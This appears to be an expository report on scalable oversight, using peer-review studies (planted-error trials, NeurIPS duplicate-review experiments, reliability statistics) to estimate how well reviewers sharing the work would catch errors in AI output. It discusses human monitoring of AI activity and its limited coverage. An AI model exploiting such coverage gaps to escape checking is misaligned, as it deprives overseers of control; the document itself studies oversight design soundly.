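# What Studies of Peer Review Show About Dividing the Checking of AI Output Among Many Reviewers

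## The checking problem and why peer review is evidence about it

Scalable oversight is the AI-safety field's name for methods that let people supervise AI systems whose output is too plentiful or too difficult for them to check directly. These two problems are easy to confuse. A person could read a difficult output carefully in full and still not know whether it was right. In the other case, there are too many outputs to read, even though a competent person could judge any one of them in an afternoon.

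The term "scalable oversight" originally described a problem caused by limited time. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) used the example of a robot that cleans an office. The owner wants roughly the verdict a person would give after inspecting the room for a few hours, but nobody can spend that long on every training example. The robot therefore learns from signals that are quick to check, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. These signals match what the owner cares about imperfectly, and the paper treats the problem as one of using limited oversight well.

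Later work put more weight on difficulty. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defined scalable oversight as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task needs. In its experiments, non-specialists answered hard exam questions, and questions about a short story, with help from a chatbot that often made mistakes. With this help, they scored about 10 percentage points higher than the chatbot alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided, though the results rest on only four people per task. Participants had five minutes for a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. They could have judged the answers well with more time, so one of the two tasks was hard because of volume.

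Most proposed methods still aim at hard judgements. In debate, for instance, two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person judges the arguments instead of the task itself (*Trustworthy Agentic AI*, 2026). Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue, without measuring it, that the quantity of output threatens to overwhelm human overseers long before AI work passes beyond expert understanding. They know of no literature on scaling human oversight to large volumes of output. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, calculate from reports by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that its automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week and that people read about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. The monitors flag only one or two of every thousand transcripts.

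An organisation that wants people to read more than this has to split up the reading. Distributed review means checking a body of work by dividing it among many reviewers, none of whom sees all of it. Here, "reviewer" means a person, and "AI reviewer" means a model that does the same job. Distributed review mainly helps with volume, which is the main subject from here on. It helps less when the work is hard to understand, because ten people who cannot follow a proof are not much better placed to check it than one.

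Dividing the work can also help with difficulty when a task is too hard for any single expert only because it spans several fields. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses "complementary labels", which record that a particular answer is wrong without recording which answer is right. Specialists can supply many of these labels, and the paper shows how to use them to estimate a system's performance without bias.

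*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a more worrying case, a future in which AI agents do most of the research on whether new AI systems are safe. Human overseers would then face a great many outputs on questions where human judgement is systematically flawed. Even if each output were correct on its own, the whole collection could be misleading because the outputs rest on the same unexamined assumptions. A reviewer who sees only one piece of the collection has little chance of noticing that. Bowkis and colleagues compare these overseers to a funding body evaluating what a research grant has produced. The comparison is useful because researchers have studied for decades how well funding bodies, journals and conferences judge scientific work.

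### How peer review divides the work

Peer review is the critical assessment of scientific work by experts who are usually not on the staff of the organization making the decision. Nobody at a large journal or funding agency reads every submission with equal care. Each submission typically goes to a few reviewers, and someone else uses their opinions to make a decision.

A journal editor first decides whether a manuscript deserves review, then chooses the reviewers. Springer, a large scientific publisher, expects its editors to find at least two for a research paper and asks those reviewers to examine all the data, including supplementary files, according to its *Peer Review Policy, Process and Guidance*. *Lifting the curtain on editorial decisions* says that editors at the Nature Portfolio journals typically use two or three, chosen to assess different aspects of the paper. At most Springer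 journals, the reviewers know who wrote the manuscript, but the authors don't know who reviewed it. The editor makes the final decision, and *C. Responsibilities in the Submission and Peer-Review Process*, guidance from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, allows a journal to ignore its reviewers' recommendations, favourable or not.

Conferences are the main place of publication in computer science, and they have to place thousands of papers at once, so software does much of the assigning. Reviewers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, bid on the papers they would like to read. *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process* (2017), which uses the conference's former abbreviation, gives the formula behind that year's matching:

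score = b × (affinity + subject)

The affinity term comes from a paper-matching system and the subject term from a comparison of subject areas. Each runs from 0 to 1, and the bid *b* runs from 0.25 to 1. The score depended heavily on willingness to review. A reviewer with a perfect match and the lowest bid scored 0.5, while one with a third of the match and the highest bid scored 0.67.

Each paper again has few reviewers. Cognitive Computational Neuroscience, another conference, asks for three or four. At NeurIPS, reviewers do not see the authors' names and do not have to read the supplementary material. The NeurIPS (2026) review form also lets reviewers rate themselves "fairly confident" while stating that they did not carefully check the mathematics and other details. An area chair, a researcher in charge of a batch of papers, weighs the reviews and the authors' replies and makes a decision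 with a more senior chair. The program chairs settle the complicated cases.

Funders review plans instead of finished work. At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the NIH Center for Scientific Review (2022) refers each application to an institute that might pay for it and to a "study section", a panel of scientists that will judge its merit. An official assigns the application to particular members of the panel, who send in scores before the meeting. These early scores often determine which applications the panel discusses, according to the University of Arizona's guidance for applicants. Other eligible members then score the application too, although NIAID's *First-Level Peer Review*, a guide from one of the institutes, warns applicants that most reviewers only scan each one. The final score is the mean of all the members' scores, multiplied by ten. In the second stage of what NIH's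 *2.4 The Peer Review Process* describes as a dual review system, a council considers how well the project fits the institute's mission. The institute's director then makes the funding decision.

Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, points out that reviewers in these systems judge plausibility, rigour and coherence from indirect signs, such as the choice of methods, and do not normally rerun the analysis. Some medical editors ask an independent statistician to analyse trial data, but this is an addition to ordinary review. Catching errors is also only one purpose of peer review, which helps editors choose papers that suit their journal and helps authors improve their papers. A low catch rate may therefore partly reflect what the reviewers thought their job was.

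### Ten reports and three reviewers

Suppose an AI system writes ten reports. Reports 3 and 8 contain one error each, and the other eight have none. Three reviewers, A, B and C, read all ten and flag the ones they think contain errors.

The detection rate is the share of the errors present that a reviewer reports. The false alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that a reviewer wrongly flags. To act on three sets of flags, the organisation also needs a pooling rule, which turns several reviews into one decision.

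| Reviewer or pooling rule | Reports flagged | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 3, 5 | 1 of 2 (50%) | 1 of 8 (12.5%) |
| Reviewer B | 3 | 1 of 2 (50%) | 0 of 8 (0%) |
| Reviewer C | 8, 9 | 1 of 2 (50%) | 1 of 8 (12.5%) |
| Act if anyone flags | 3, 5, 8, 9 | 2 of 2 (100%) | 2 of 8 (25%) |
| Act if a majority flags | 3 | 1 of 2 (50%) | 0 of 8 (0%) |
| Act only if all three flag | none | 0 of 2 (0%) | 0 of 8 (0%) |

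The reviewers do the same work in the last three rows, but the organisation catches every error, half of them or none, depending on the rule. The rule that catches every error also sends two sound reports back for needless checking. Real institutions also use different rules. At Springer, one reviewer's concern can be enough for a manuscript to be rejected, whereas NIH takes an average, so the other reviewers may outweigh one who is worried.

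Reliability is how far reviewers of the same work agree. A and C give the same verdict on six reports out of ten, which is less than chance would produce. Two people who each flagged two reports at random would agree on 6.8 of the ten on average, because they would both pass most of the reports. Researchers therefore often use kappa, which measures agreement between two judges after subtracting what chance would produce, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For A and C it is −0.25. High reliability does not show that reviewers are right, since all three would have agreed perfectly if they had passed every report and caught nothing.

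### Finding errors, giving a verdict, ranking

An organisation can ask a reviewer to list the errors in an output, pass or fail it, or rank it against others. These are different tasks, but peer review forms tend to combine several of them. A NeurIPS reviewer describes a paper's weaknesses and then gives it an overall score from 1 to 6, where 1 to 3 favour rejection and 4 to 6 favour acceptance. NIH relies more on ranking. An application's percentile is roughly the percentage of the study section's applications over the past year that received a better score.

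Success at one job is weak evidence of success at another. If a report has five errors, a reviewer who finds one and fails the report has given the right verdict but detected only 20% of the errors. If the organisation then corrects that one error and releases the report, four remain. Another reviewer might find all five, think them minor, and pass the report. Boudreau concludes from the experimental literature that peer review is more dependable for filtering out unacceptable submissions than for ranking the better ones. Poor results on ranking therefore need not mean that reviewers would be poor at stopping bad work, and good results on verdicts don't show that they find most of the errors.

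### Three ways of studying reviewers

The quality of a review is hard to measure because no standard exists to measure it against, as Aczel, Barwich and colleagues (2025) observe in *The present and future of peer review*. Scientists often learn whether a paper was correct only years later, after others have tried to build on it. Researchers have nonetheless found three ways to make progress.

In duplicate review, separate reviewers or panels judge the same work, and their results are compared. This requires no answer key. The comparison shows how much a submission's outcome depends on who reviews it, but not which reviewers, if any, were right.

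In some studies, experimenters deliberately plant errors in a document and count how many each reviewer reports. Because the experimenters know what errors they planted, this count gives a detection rate directly. These studies come closest to the question an organisation would ask about checking AI output. However, planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones. False alarms are also hard to measure, because a reviewer who objects to another passage may have found a real flaw that the experimenters missed.

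Randomised trials test a change to the review process, such as a checklist or training, by randomly choosing which reviewers get it and comparing them with those who do not. A difference between the groups larger than chance would explain is good evidence that the change caused it. The choice of outcome matters, because reviews can become longer or more polite without catching more errors. Using planted errors partly avoids this problem, since the trial can then measure whether the change made reviewers catch more. Such trials are also scarce. Aczel and colleagues note that they are hard to run and that randomly assigning papers to different review procedures raises ethical concerns. Boudreau counts 52 published experiments inside working review systems through 2025, including re-evaluations and planted-flaw studies as well as trials, but excluding conference proceedings. These experiments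 rarely measure cost or delay, and many of the changes they tested altered how reviewers behaved but barely affected their judgements.

### The question

Given how well human reviewers have performed when someone measured them, what share of the errors in AI output would a divided workforce catch, and what would raise that share? If the outputs that people read are a random selection, the answer is a product of three numbers:

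share of errors caught = share of outputs read × share of their errors that at least one reviewer reports × share of those reported errors on which the pooling rule leads to action

Suppose people read a fifth of an organisation's AI outputs and report half of the errors in them, and the organisation's rule for handling reports leads it to act on four-fifths of the errors reported. The organisation then catches 8% of its errors. The budget largely determines how many outputs people can read, although choosing them well can catch more errors than choosing at random. Peer review provides evidence about the share of errors that readers report and the share of those reports that are acted on. This evidence is indirect, so any figure for AI output based on it is an inference. The measurements come from scientists reading other scientists' work, and AI output may go wrong in ways that these readers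 are not used to looking for.

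## Measuring how many errors a reviewer catches

Medical journals have tested their reviewers by planting errors in papers. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review that covers both human peer review and research by AI agents, reports that reviewers in controlled trials found between a quarter and a third of the planted errors. Most of the evidence comes from three large trials: two at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, and one at an emergency medicine journal.

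### The trials at medical journals

Godlee and colleagues (1998) took a paper that the *BMJ* had accepted for publication, introduced eight weaknesses, and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers, 221 of whom returned a report. On average, a report commented on two of the eight weaknesses, or 25%.

The trial mainly tested two reforms: hiding the authors' names from reviewers and making reviewers sign their reports. Neither had a measurable effect on detection, and group averages ranged from 1.7 to 2.1. One group did not know they were in a study, and their scores did not differ significantly from those of the other groups, so the low scores probably don't come from reviewers treating the paper as an exercise. Hiding the names may have changed the verdicts, however. Reviewers who could not see the names noticed about as many weaknesses as the others but had about half the odds of recommending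 rejection, a difference at the edge of statistical significance.

For *Who reviews the reviewers?* (1998), Baxt and colleagues wrote a fictitious manuscript about a trial of a migraine drug and put 10 major and 13 minor errors in it. *Annals of Emergency Medicine* sent it to all its reviewers and got 203 reviews back. On average, the reviewers identified about a third of the major errors. About 68% did not realise that the results failed to support the conclusions, which is arguably the most important thing for a reader to notice.

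*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) analysed the largest of the three trials, which randomly assigned 607 *BMJ* reviewers to one of two kinds of training or to none and sent them all the same three papers over the course of the study. Each paper had nine major and five minor errors of method. Reviewers read the first paper before any training and found an average of 2.58 of its nine major errors, or 29%. They found an average of 2.71 in the second paper and 3.0 in the third, and training had only a slight effect.

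Reviewers differed a good deal from one another. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article critical of academic publishing, gives a standard deviation of 1.9 around the average of 2.58. If every reviewer had had the same 29% chance of finding each error, the standard deviation would have been about 1.4:

√(9 × 0.29 × 0.71) ≈ 1.36

The extra spread means some reviewers were consistently better than others, or tried harder. Journal editors seem to have some idea which ones are better. Callaham and colleagues (1998) found that reviewers whom editors rated highly reported twice as many flaws in a fictitious manuscript as those they rated poorly.

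Reviewers also caught some errors more often than others. In all three of the *BMJ* papers, they most often noticed biased randomisation, a fault in how a trial decides which patients get which treatment. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection named it. Schroter and colleagues warn editors not to expect reviewers to catch most major errors, "particularly those concerned with the context of study". Bad randomisation is probably easier to catch because readers can see it in the methods section and medical researchers learn early to look for it, whereas noticing that a study has the wrong context requires comparing it with things that are not in the manuscript. The 29% average therefore combines some errors that about half of reviewers catch with others that very few catch.

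### One flaw in a machine-learning paper

Eight to ten serious errors is a lot for one manuscript. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who studies peer review, ran a test closer to the case of a good paper with one error. His team wrote a paper and made three variants, each with one major error in a claimed key contribution. They collected 79 reviews through the review process of a leading AI conference between 2022 and 2024, with the cooperation of its program chairs. The errors were in the main text, so no reviewer could have missed them by skipping an appendix. Shah described the design in slides for NeurIPS's *The Role of AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2025) and also reports the test in a survey of research on peer review.

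*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026), which Shah co-wrote, reports that only one of the 79 reviews identified an inserted flaw. At the *BMJ* trial's rate of 29%, about 23 would have identified one.

| Test | Reviews | Serious errors per paper | Average found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Godlee and colleagues | 221 | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| Baxt and colleagues | 203 | 10 | about 3.4 | about 34% |
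| Schroter and colleagues, first paper | 418 to 522 | 9 | 2.58 | 29% |
| Schroter and colleagues, second paper | 418 to 522 | 9 | 2.71 | 30% |
| Schroter and colleagues, third paper | 418 to 522 | 9 | 3.0 | 33% |
| Shah's conference test | 79 | 1 | 0.01 | 1.3% |

Chance cannot explain a gap this large. With one success in 79 independent tries, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 7%, but not 29%. The choice of errors might explain much of the gap. All the reviews concern versions of a single paper and only three different errors, which were probably not equally hard to find. Shah calls generalisability an important limitation. The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2025), reporting on a talk by Shah, says that the AI model GPT-4 caught the most obvious flaw every time but caught a less obvious one only when prompted to check the right section.

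Reviewers' habits may also matter. An error in a key technical contribution may come to light only if someone works through the argument, and the NeurIPS form lets a reviewer report being "fairly confident" without having checked the mathematics. The 1.3% is best read as a warning about what can happen with a single technical error, since the result is too narrow to serve as a general estimate.

### Fabricated citations at NeurIPS

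GPTZero, a company that makes software for detecting AI-generated text, looked for errors that nobody had planted. It scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025. Its tool flagged citations that it could not trace to any real publication, and staff checked each one by hand. They found 100 fabricated citations in 53 papers, about 1% of those scanned. Each paper had gone to three to five expert reviewers.

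In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) sorted the 100 citations by what was wrong with them. In 66, the authors, title and publication details were all invented. Another 27 mixed true and false details, for instance by crediting a group of real researchers with a paper they had not written. Four had a working identifier that led to a different paper. Two were unfinished placeholders, one of which gave the author's name as "Firstname Lastname".

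Ansari argues that the fabrications got through because they were deceptive in several ways at once. A title might sound right for the field while the link next to it opened a genuine paper, so one quick check would satisfy a hurried reviewer. This may be true of some of the citations, but the study has no record of what the reviewers checked. The placeholders suggest that the reviewers of that paper probably did not read the reference list at all, since anyone who did would have seen that "Firstname Lastname" is not a real name. Ansari also concludes that checking citations is not part of a reviewer's normal work at such conferences. If so, the reviewers' failure shows that a group of experts can miss even an easy error when none of them is expected to check for it. It shows little about their ability, because a one-minute search for the title would have exposed most of these citations.

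The case does not give a detection rate, because GPTZero looked only at accepted papers. Its count therefore excludes any fabricated citation that a reviewer caught and an author then removed. A similar check of papers still under review at ICLR, another machine-learning conference, partly fills this gap. It found more than 50 fabrications, some in papers with average ratings of 8 out of 10. The counts also leave out citations that misrepresent the findings of real papers. A false citation may also not come from the author's own AI system. Ansari traced one of the 100 to the reference list of an earlier paper, whose authors later corrected it.

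People may disagree about whether these errors are serious. Fortune (2026) notes that, under long-standing academic norms, a single fabricated citation would in principle be grounds for rejecting a paper. In practice, a paper with one false reference may still have sound results. Ansari replies that readers can't trace a claim back to a source that does not exist. The distribution of the errors matters more here, since 49 of the 53 papers had only one or two fabricated citations. Reviewers had otherwise judged these papers to be among the best quarter of submissions.

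### The defence that bad papers still get rejected

Defenders of peer review can accept these numbers and still say that the trials measure the wrong thing, because an editor deciding whether to publish a paper doesn't need a complete list of its faults. One fatal flaw is enough to reject it, so a reviewer who names three out of nine has found more than the editor needs.

Baxt's results support the view that peer review can work as a filter even when reviewers catch a small share of the errors. Of the 203 reviews, 117 recommended rejection, 67 recommended revision, 15 recommended acceptance, and four gave no verdict. An editor who followed this advice would not have published the manuscript as it stood, even though the reviewers did not identify about two-thirds of its major errors. Reviewers who recommended rejection had also identified more of the major errors (39%) than those who recommended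 revision (30%) or acceptance (17%).

The 67 requests for revision weaken the defence. If the authors had corrected everything that a typical one of these reviewers named, the revised manuscript would have looked better but still contained about seven of its ten major errors.

A larger problem is that the manuscript in the trial was so bad. Take the *BMJ* figure of 0.29 as the chance that a reviewer reports any one error, and assume for the moment that the chances are independent, so that finding one error makes finding another neither more nor less likely. A reviewer misses all nine errors only by missing each of them in turn:

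chance of reporting at least one of nine = 1 − (1 − 0.29)⁹ = 1 − 0.71⁹ ≈ 0.95

For a paper with a single error the same formula gives 1 − 0.71, or 29%.

| Errors in the output | Chance of reporting at least one | Chance of reporting all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 29% |
| 2 | 50% | 8% |
| 3 | 64% | 2% |
| 5 | 82% | 0.2% |
| 9 | 95% | 0.001% |

A reviewer who works the same way on every paper stops 95% of very sloppy papers but lets through 71% of papers with one fatal flaw. The defence holds for very sloppy papers, and trials that plant eight or ten errors in a paper can make it seem to hold for papers with one fatal flaw too.

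This matters when an organisation judges its own results. For example, it might have 100 AI-written reports, of which ten have nine serious errors each, 20 have one, and 70 have none. One reviewer reads each report, and the organisation withholds any report in which the reviewer finds an error. Ignoring false alarms, it withholds about 9.5 of the ten reports with nine errors but only about six of the 20 with one. The withheld reports contain 83% of all the errors, which looks like a success, but about half of the 30 flawed reports still go out. Nearly all of these have only one error and otherwise look like good work, so they are the flawed reports that readers are most likely to trust.

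The assumption of independence is false in at least one respect, because the *BMJ* reviewers varied more than it allows. More of them must therefore have found nothing than the formula predicts. A standard correction gives each reviewer a personal detection rate, drawn from a beta distribution that matches both the average of 2.58 errors found and the standard deviation of 1.9. This lowers the chance of finding at least one of nine errors from 95% to about 86%. Differences in difficulty between the errors raise that chance. For a given average, a reviewer is least likely to find anything when all nine errors are equally hard, so one easy error among them makes the paper more likely to be stopped. With either adjustment, an average reviewer still has a 29% chance of catching a lone error of average difficulty. The chance is probably lower for an error of context.

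An obvious error could also draw a reviewer's attention away from a subtle one. Nobody seems to have tested this properly on human reviewers, but *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) looked for it in AI reviewers that read papers with four planted errors each. The severity of each error was random, so errors with blatant neighbours could be compared with errors whose neighbours were merely clear. The detection rate was 4.9 percentage points lower for errors with blatant neighbours, with a 95% interval from 11.8 points lower to 1.2 points higher. This is consistent with either no effect or a moderate one. Human reviewers might well be more easily distracted, since they get tired and have other work to do.

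### When a reviewer says nothing

A planted-error trial counts only the errors reviewers write down, which may be fewer than they noticed. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, unknowingly took part in one of the *BMJ*'s tests. Richard Smith, the journal's former editor, had written that none of 300 reviewers spotted more than five of eight planted errors. Greenhalgh replied in a letter to *Times Higher Education* that the paper had seemed so poor that it could probably never be published. Greenhalgh's report had therefore listed three fatal flaws and offered a fuller review if the editors wanted one, but they never asked for it. The trial presumably recorded Greenhalgh as finding three errors and missing five.

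Greenhalgh suspects that many others did the same, and objects more generally that the *BMJ* treated reviewing as a technical job of spotting errors rather than a matter of interpretation and judgement. This objection is a good one when reviewers are advising on publication. It is weaker when an organisation wants to correct an output and use it, because any flaw that a reviewer notices but does not report stays in the output.

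The trials offer some evidence that the low detection rate was not mainly due to reviewers stopping early. A reviewer who recommends rejection has a reason to stop after finding a few fatal flaws, but one who thinks the paper publishable should want the authors to fix whatever is wrong. If stopping early were the main cause of low scores, reviewers who did not reject the paper should have reported more errors than those who did. In the *BMJ* trial they reported fewer. Under 40% of them mentioned the biased randomisation in any of the three papers, and it is hard to see why someone would notice that a trial's central procedure was faulty and let the paper go forward without saying so. Baxt's reviewers show the same pattern.

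Shah's test also suggests that reviewers usually leave errors out because they didn't notice them. It had only one planted error, so reviewers can't have omitted it because they had already listed several other planted ones, though the paper may have had unplanned faults too. In the medical trials, reviewers surely saw some of the two-thirds of errors that went unreported and didn't bother to mention them, so the true rate of noticing is higher than 29% by an unknown amount. But they still seem to have missed most of the errors they didn't report.

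### Planted errors and natural ones

Experimenters choose which errors to plant, and their choice largely determines what share of them reviewers catch. They may choose textbook mistakes, which are easier to recognise than the mistakes authors make without realising it. Unlike planted errors, natural ones have also survived the authors' own checking.

Planted errors can also be harder to catch than natural ones, particularly when the experimenter removes something. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test of AI reviewers on 100 errors planted in psychology papers. In one paper, the experimenters deleted the details of pre-registration, the practice of publishing a study's plan before collecting data, and a statement that the paper reported every measure. Without these, a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and reported the best. None of the AI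 reviewers mentioned the missing information unprompted. An omission leaves no false sentence to notice, so a reviewer has to know what should be there. The study also notes that the planted errors could have been checked more thoroughly and that a few may not be errors. A reviewer who correctly ignores one of those is still marked as having missed an error.

A further difficulty is that nobody knows how common each type of error is in real papers. The same study suggests estimating this from detection rates, so that if reviewers catch only 10% of some type of error, the true number is taken to be ten times what they report. In an invented example, reviewers of a large set of papers report 60 errors of randomisation and 10 of context, and planted-error tests put their detection rates at 60% and 10%. The papers would then contain about 100 of each. Someone who looked only at the reports would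 think randomisation errors were six times as common, and might train reviewers to look for even more of them. The correction assumes that planted errors of each type are as hard to find as natural ones. It also fails for any type of error that reviewers never report.

Natural errors do get past reviewers in large numbers. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used a checker based on OpenAI's GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in 2,500 published, peer-reviewed machine-learning papers, and it reported an average of 4.7 per paper. Human experts examined 316 of the reported mistakes and confirmed 83% of them, which suggests about 3.9 real mistakes per paper. More than half of the reported mistakes were mathematical, such as incorrect formulas and invalid steps in proofs. As with the NeurIPS citations, we can't calculate a detection rate without knowing how many mistakes the reviewers had found and the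 authors had corrected before publication. Some of the mistakes may also have been too small for reviewers to mention.

### The missing false alarms

The medical trials report detection rates but not false alarm rates, so a reviewer who objected to every feature of a manuscript would have scored nine out of nine. In both *BMJ* trials, every reviewer received a manuscript with errors in it, so the results cannot show how often the same reviewers would have objected to a sound one.

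The reviewers probably didn't reach 29% by objecting at random, since the errors they named were specific. But an organisation can't plan its work without also knowing how often reviewers flag sound outputs. Suppose that 20 of 100 outputs contain one error each and that reviewers catch 29% of them, making about six correct flags. If reviewers also flag 2% of the 80 sound outputs, there are fewer than two false flags, and someone who follows up a flag will usually find a real error. If they flag 20% of the sound outputs, there are 16 false flags, and almost three-quarters of the follow-up work is spent on sound outputs. To measure the rate of false flags, a trial would have to give some of its reviewers a copy without errors.

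## Deciding what verdict to ask for: how far reviewers agree

Anyone organizing the checking of AI output must first decide whether reviewers should give scores, rankings, pass-or-fail verdicts or lists of defects. Having several reviewers check the same output helps with this choice by showing which kinds of verdict they agree on. If a verdict changes whenever the reviewer changes, it depends more on the reviewer than on the output, and collecting it from one person is of little use.

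### Accept or reject

In 2014, the NeurIPS organisers had two separate committees review about a tenth of the conference's submissions. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) gives the results for the 166 papers that completed the process.

| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepted | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejected | 21 | 101 |

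The committees agreed on 123 papers, or 74%. But each rejected about three-quarters of the papers, so they would have agreed on most of them even by drawing lots. Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of papers on which the committees agreed, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how many each accepted. Committee 1 accepted 43 papers and Committee 2 accepted 44, so:

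p_e = (43/166 × 44/166) + (123/166 × 122/166) ≈ 0.613

κ = (0.741 − 0.613) / (1 − 0.613) ≈ 0.33

The committees were about a third of the way from drawing lots to perfect agreement.

NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021, when it received more than five times as many submissions. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*, report that the two committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%. Chance alone would have produced 35.1%. Their counts give a kappa of 0.34 if 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews count as rejected by both committees, and 0.31 if those papers are excluded.

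The same disagreement looks worse among the accepted papers alone. In 2021, each committee rejected an average of 50.6% of the papers that the other accepted, so a rerun would have replaced about half of the accepted papers. Choosing papers at random would have replaced 77%. The 2014 result was also about half, against 75% by chance, but it rests on few papers. Lawrence's talk *Peer Review and The NIPS Experiment* estimates that between 38% and 64% of accepted papers would have been accepted again in a rerun.

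Reviewers in 2021 could also flag a paper for ethical concerns. One committee flagged 23 of the duplicated papers and the other flagged 22, and only three papers were on both lists. The committees agreed on about 96% of papers because both left the great majority unflagged, but kappa is only 0.11. Beygelzimer and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to reviewers' uncertainty about what to flag.

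Some researchers think kappa is too harsh. *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal*, a study of a German journal, argues for alternative measures, which tend to give higher values when one verdict is much more common than the other. These measures may suit a journal that wants to know how often its reviewers agree, but they are less suitable for an organisation looking for rare errors, because its reviewers could agree on 96% of outputs while almost never flagging the same one.

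### Scores

For scores, researchers more often use the intraclass correlation, or ICC:

ICC = variance between works / (variance between works + all other variance)

NeurIPS reviewers in 2014 scored papers from 1 to 10. Cortes and Lawrence used a statistical model to divide the variation in these scores into a part common to everyone who read the paper (variance 1.28), a part due to some reviewers being more generous than others (0.24), and a part due to a reviewer's particular opinion of that paper (1.27). For a single reviewer's score:

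ICC = 1.28 / (1.28 + 0.24 + 1.27) ≈ 0.46

Correcting for reviewers' generosity raises this only to 0.50. Reviewers disagree mainly because they hold different opinions of the same paper, and rescaling their scores can't fix that. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) found the same in almost 135,000 reviews from four Norwegian research funders. Removing every reviewer's general harshness or leniency would have reduced disagreement by about 1.5%.

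Most measurements of agreement are lower than the NeurIPS one. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. The average ICC was 0.34, or 0.23 under a method that gives large studies more weight, and the average kappa was 0.17. Small studies tended to report higher agreement, which the researchers take as a sign that journals are more willing to publish flattering results, so 0.23 may be closer to the truth. Neither the discipline nor hiding authors' names made a significant difference to agreement.

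Reviewers of grant proposals also often disagree. In *Chance and Consensus in Peer Review* (1981), Cole, Cole and Simon had new reviewers judge 150 proposals that the US National Science Foundation (NSF) had already considered, half of which it had funded. As Boudreau recounts, the old and new average ratings correlated at 0.60 to 0.66, and the new ratings would have reversed the funding decision for 25–30% of the proposals. Because half had been funded, random decisions would have reversed 50%, so kappa was roughly 0.4 to 0.5.

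*Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018) found much less agreement. In that study, 43 experienced reviewers judged 25 applications under conditions close to those at NIH. The ICC for the overall score was zero, with a 95% interval up to 0.14. In a larger study of the same kind, 412 scientists reviewed 48 NIH proposals. Using data from that study, *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01 grant proposals?* (Forscher, Cox and colleagues, 2019) estimates that the average of three reviewers' scores has a reliability of only 0.2.

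These low figures partly reflect the choice of proposals. NIH eventually funded every project in both studies, although reviewers saw some of the proposals in earlier, unsuccessful versions. If all the works are good, the variance between them is small, and the ICC falls even if reviewers are as careful as before. In the Norwegian data, reviewers at the Foundation Dam differed from the average score for an application by only 0.54 points on a seven-point scale, the least of the four funders. It also had the lowest ICC, 0.18, because its applications received such similar scores. At the Kavli Trust, reviewers differed by a full point, but the applications were more varied and the ICC was 0.26.

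This may also explain why *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* (Pina, Hren and Marušić, 2015) found high agreement about European grant proposals. The study measured how far apart reviewers' scores were, and scores can be close without separating better proposals from worse ones. An organisation that filters out obviously bad AI outputs before people see them should likewise expect its reviewers' ICC to drop, even if they are all as careful as before.

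### What averaging can and cannot fix

Averaging several scores cancels out some of the differences between reviewers. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of *k* reviewers when one reviewer has reliability *r*:

R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With three reviewers and Bornmann's figure of 0.34, the formula gives a reliability of 1.02 / 1.68, or 0.61. Rearranged, it shows that a reliability of 0.9 requires 9 × (1 − r) / r reviewers, rounded up.

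| Source of the single-reviewer figure | One reviewer | Average of 3 | Average of 10 | Reviewers needed for 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bornmann and colleagues, higher estimate | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 18 |
| Hesselberg and colleagues, best funder | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 23 |
| Bornmann and colleagues, lower estimate | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.75 | 31 |
| Hesselberg and colleagues, worst funder | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 41 |
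| Forscher and colleagues | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 108 |

Hardly any organisation could afford 18 readers for each output, let alone 108. Adding a few reviewers makes a score noticeably better, but routine checking can't use enough of them to make it precise.

Averaging may also help less than agreement within one committee would predict. With the NeurIPS figure of 0.50 for a single reviewer, the formula predicts a correlation of 0.75 between the average scores of two three-person committees. The actual correlation in 2014 was 0.55. Cortes and Lawrence regard this as consistent with their model, but they compare it with 0.50, the figure for individual reviewers, not averages. Working backwards from 0.55 gives a single-reviewer reliability of about 0.29, and the 2021 correlation of 0.59 gives about 0.32. Both are close to the figures from journals and funders. One possible explanation is that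 committee members influenced one another, so their scores agreed more than independent opinions would have. Discussion can have this effect. In a study of mock NIH panels, *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, Carnes and Pier (2017) show that agreement rose within panels after discussion but not between them.

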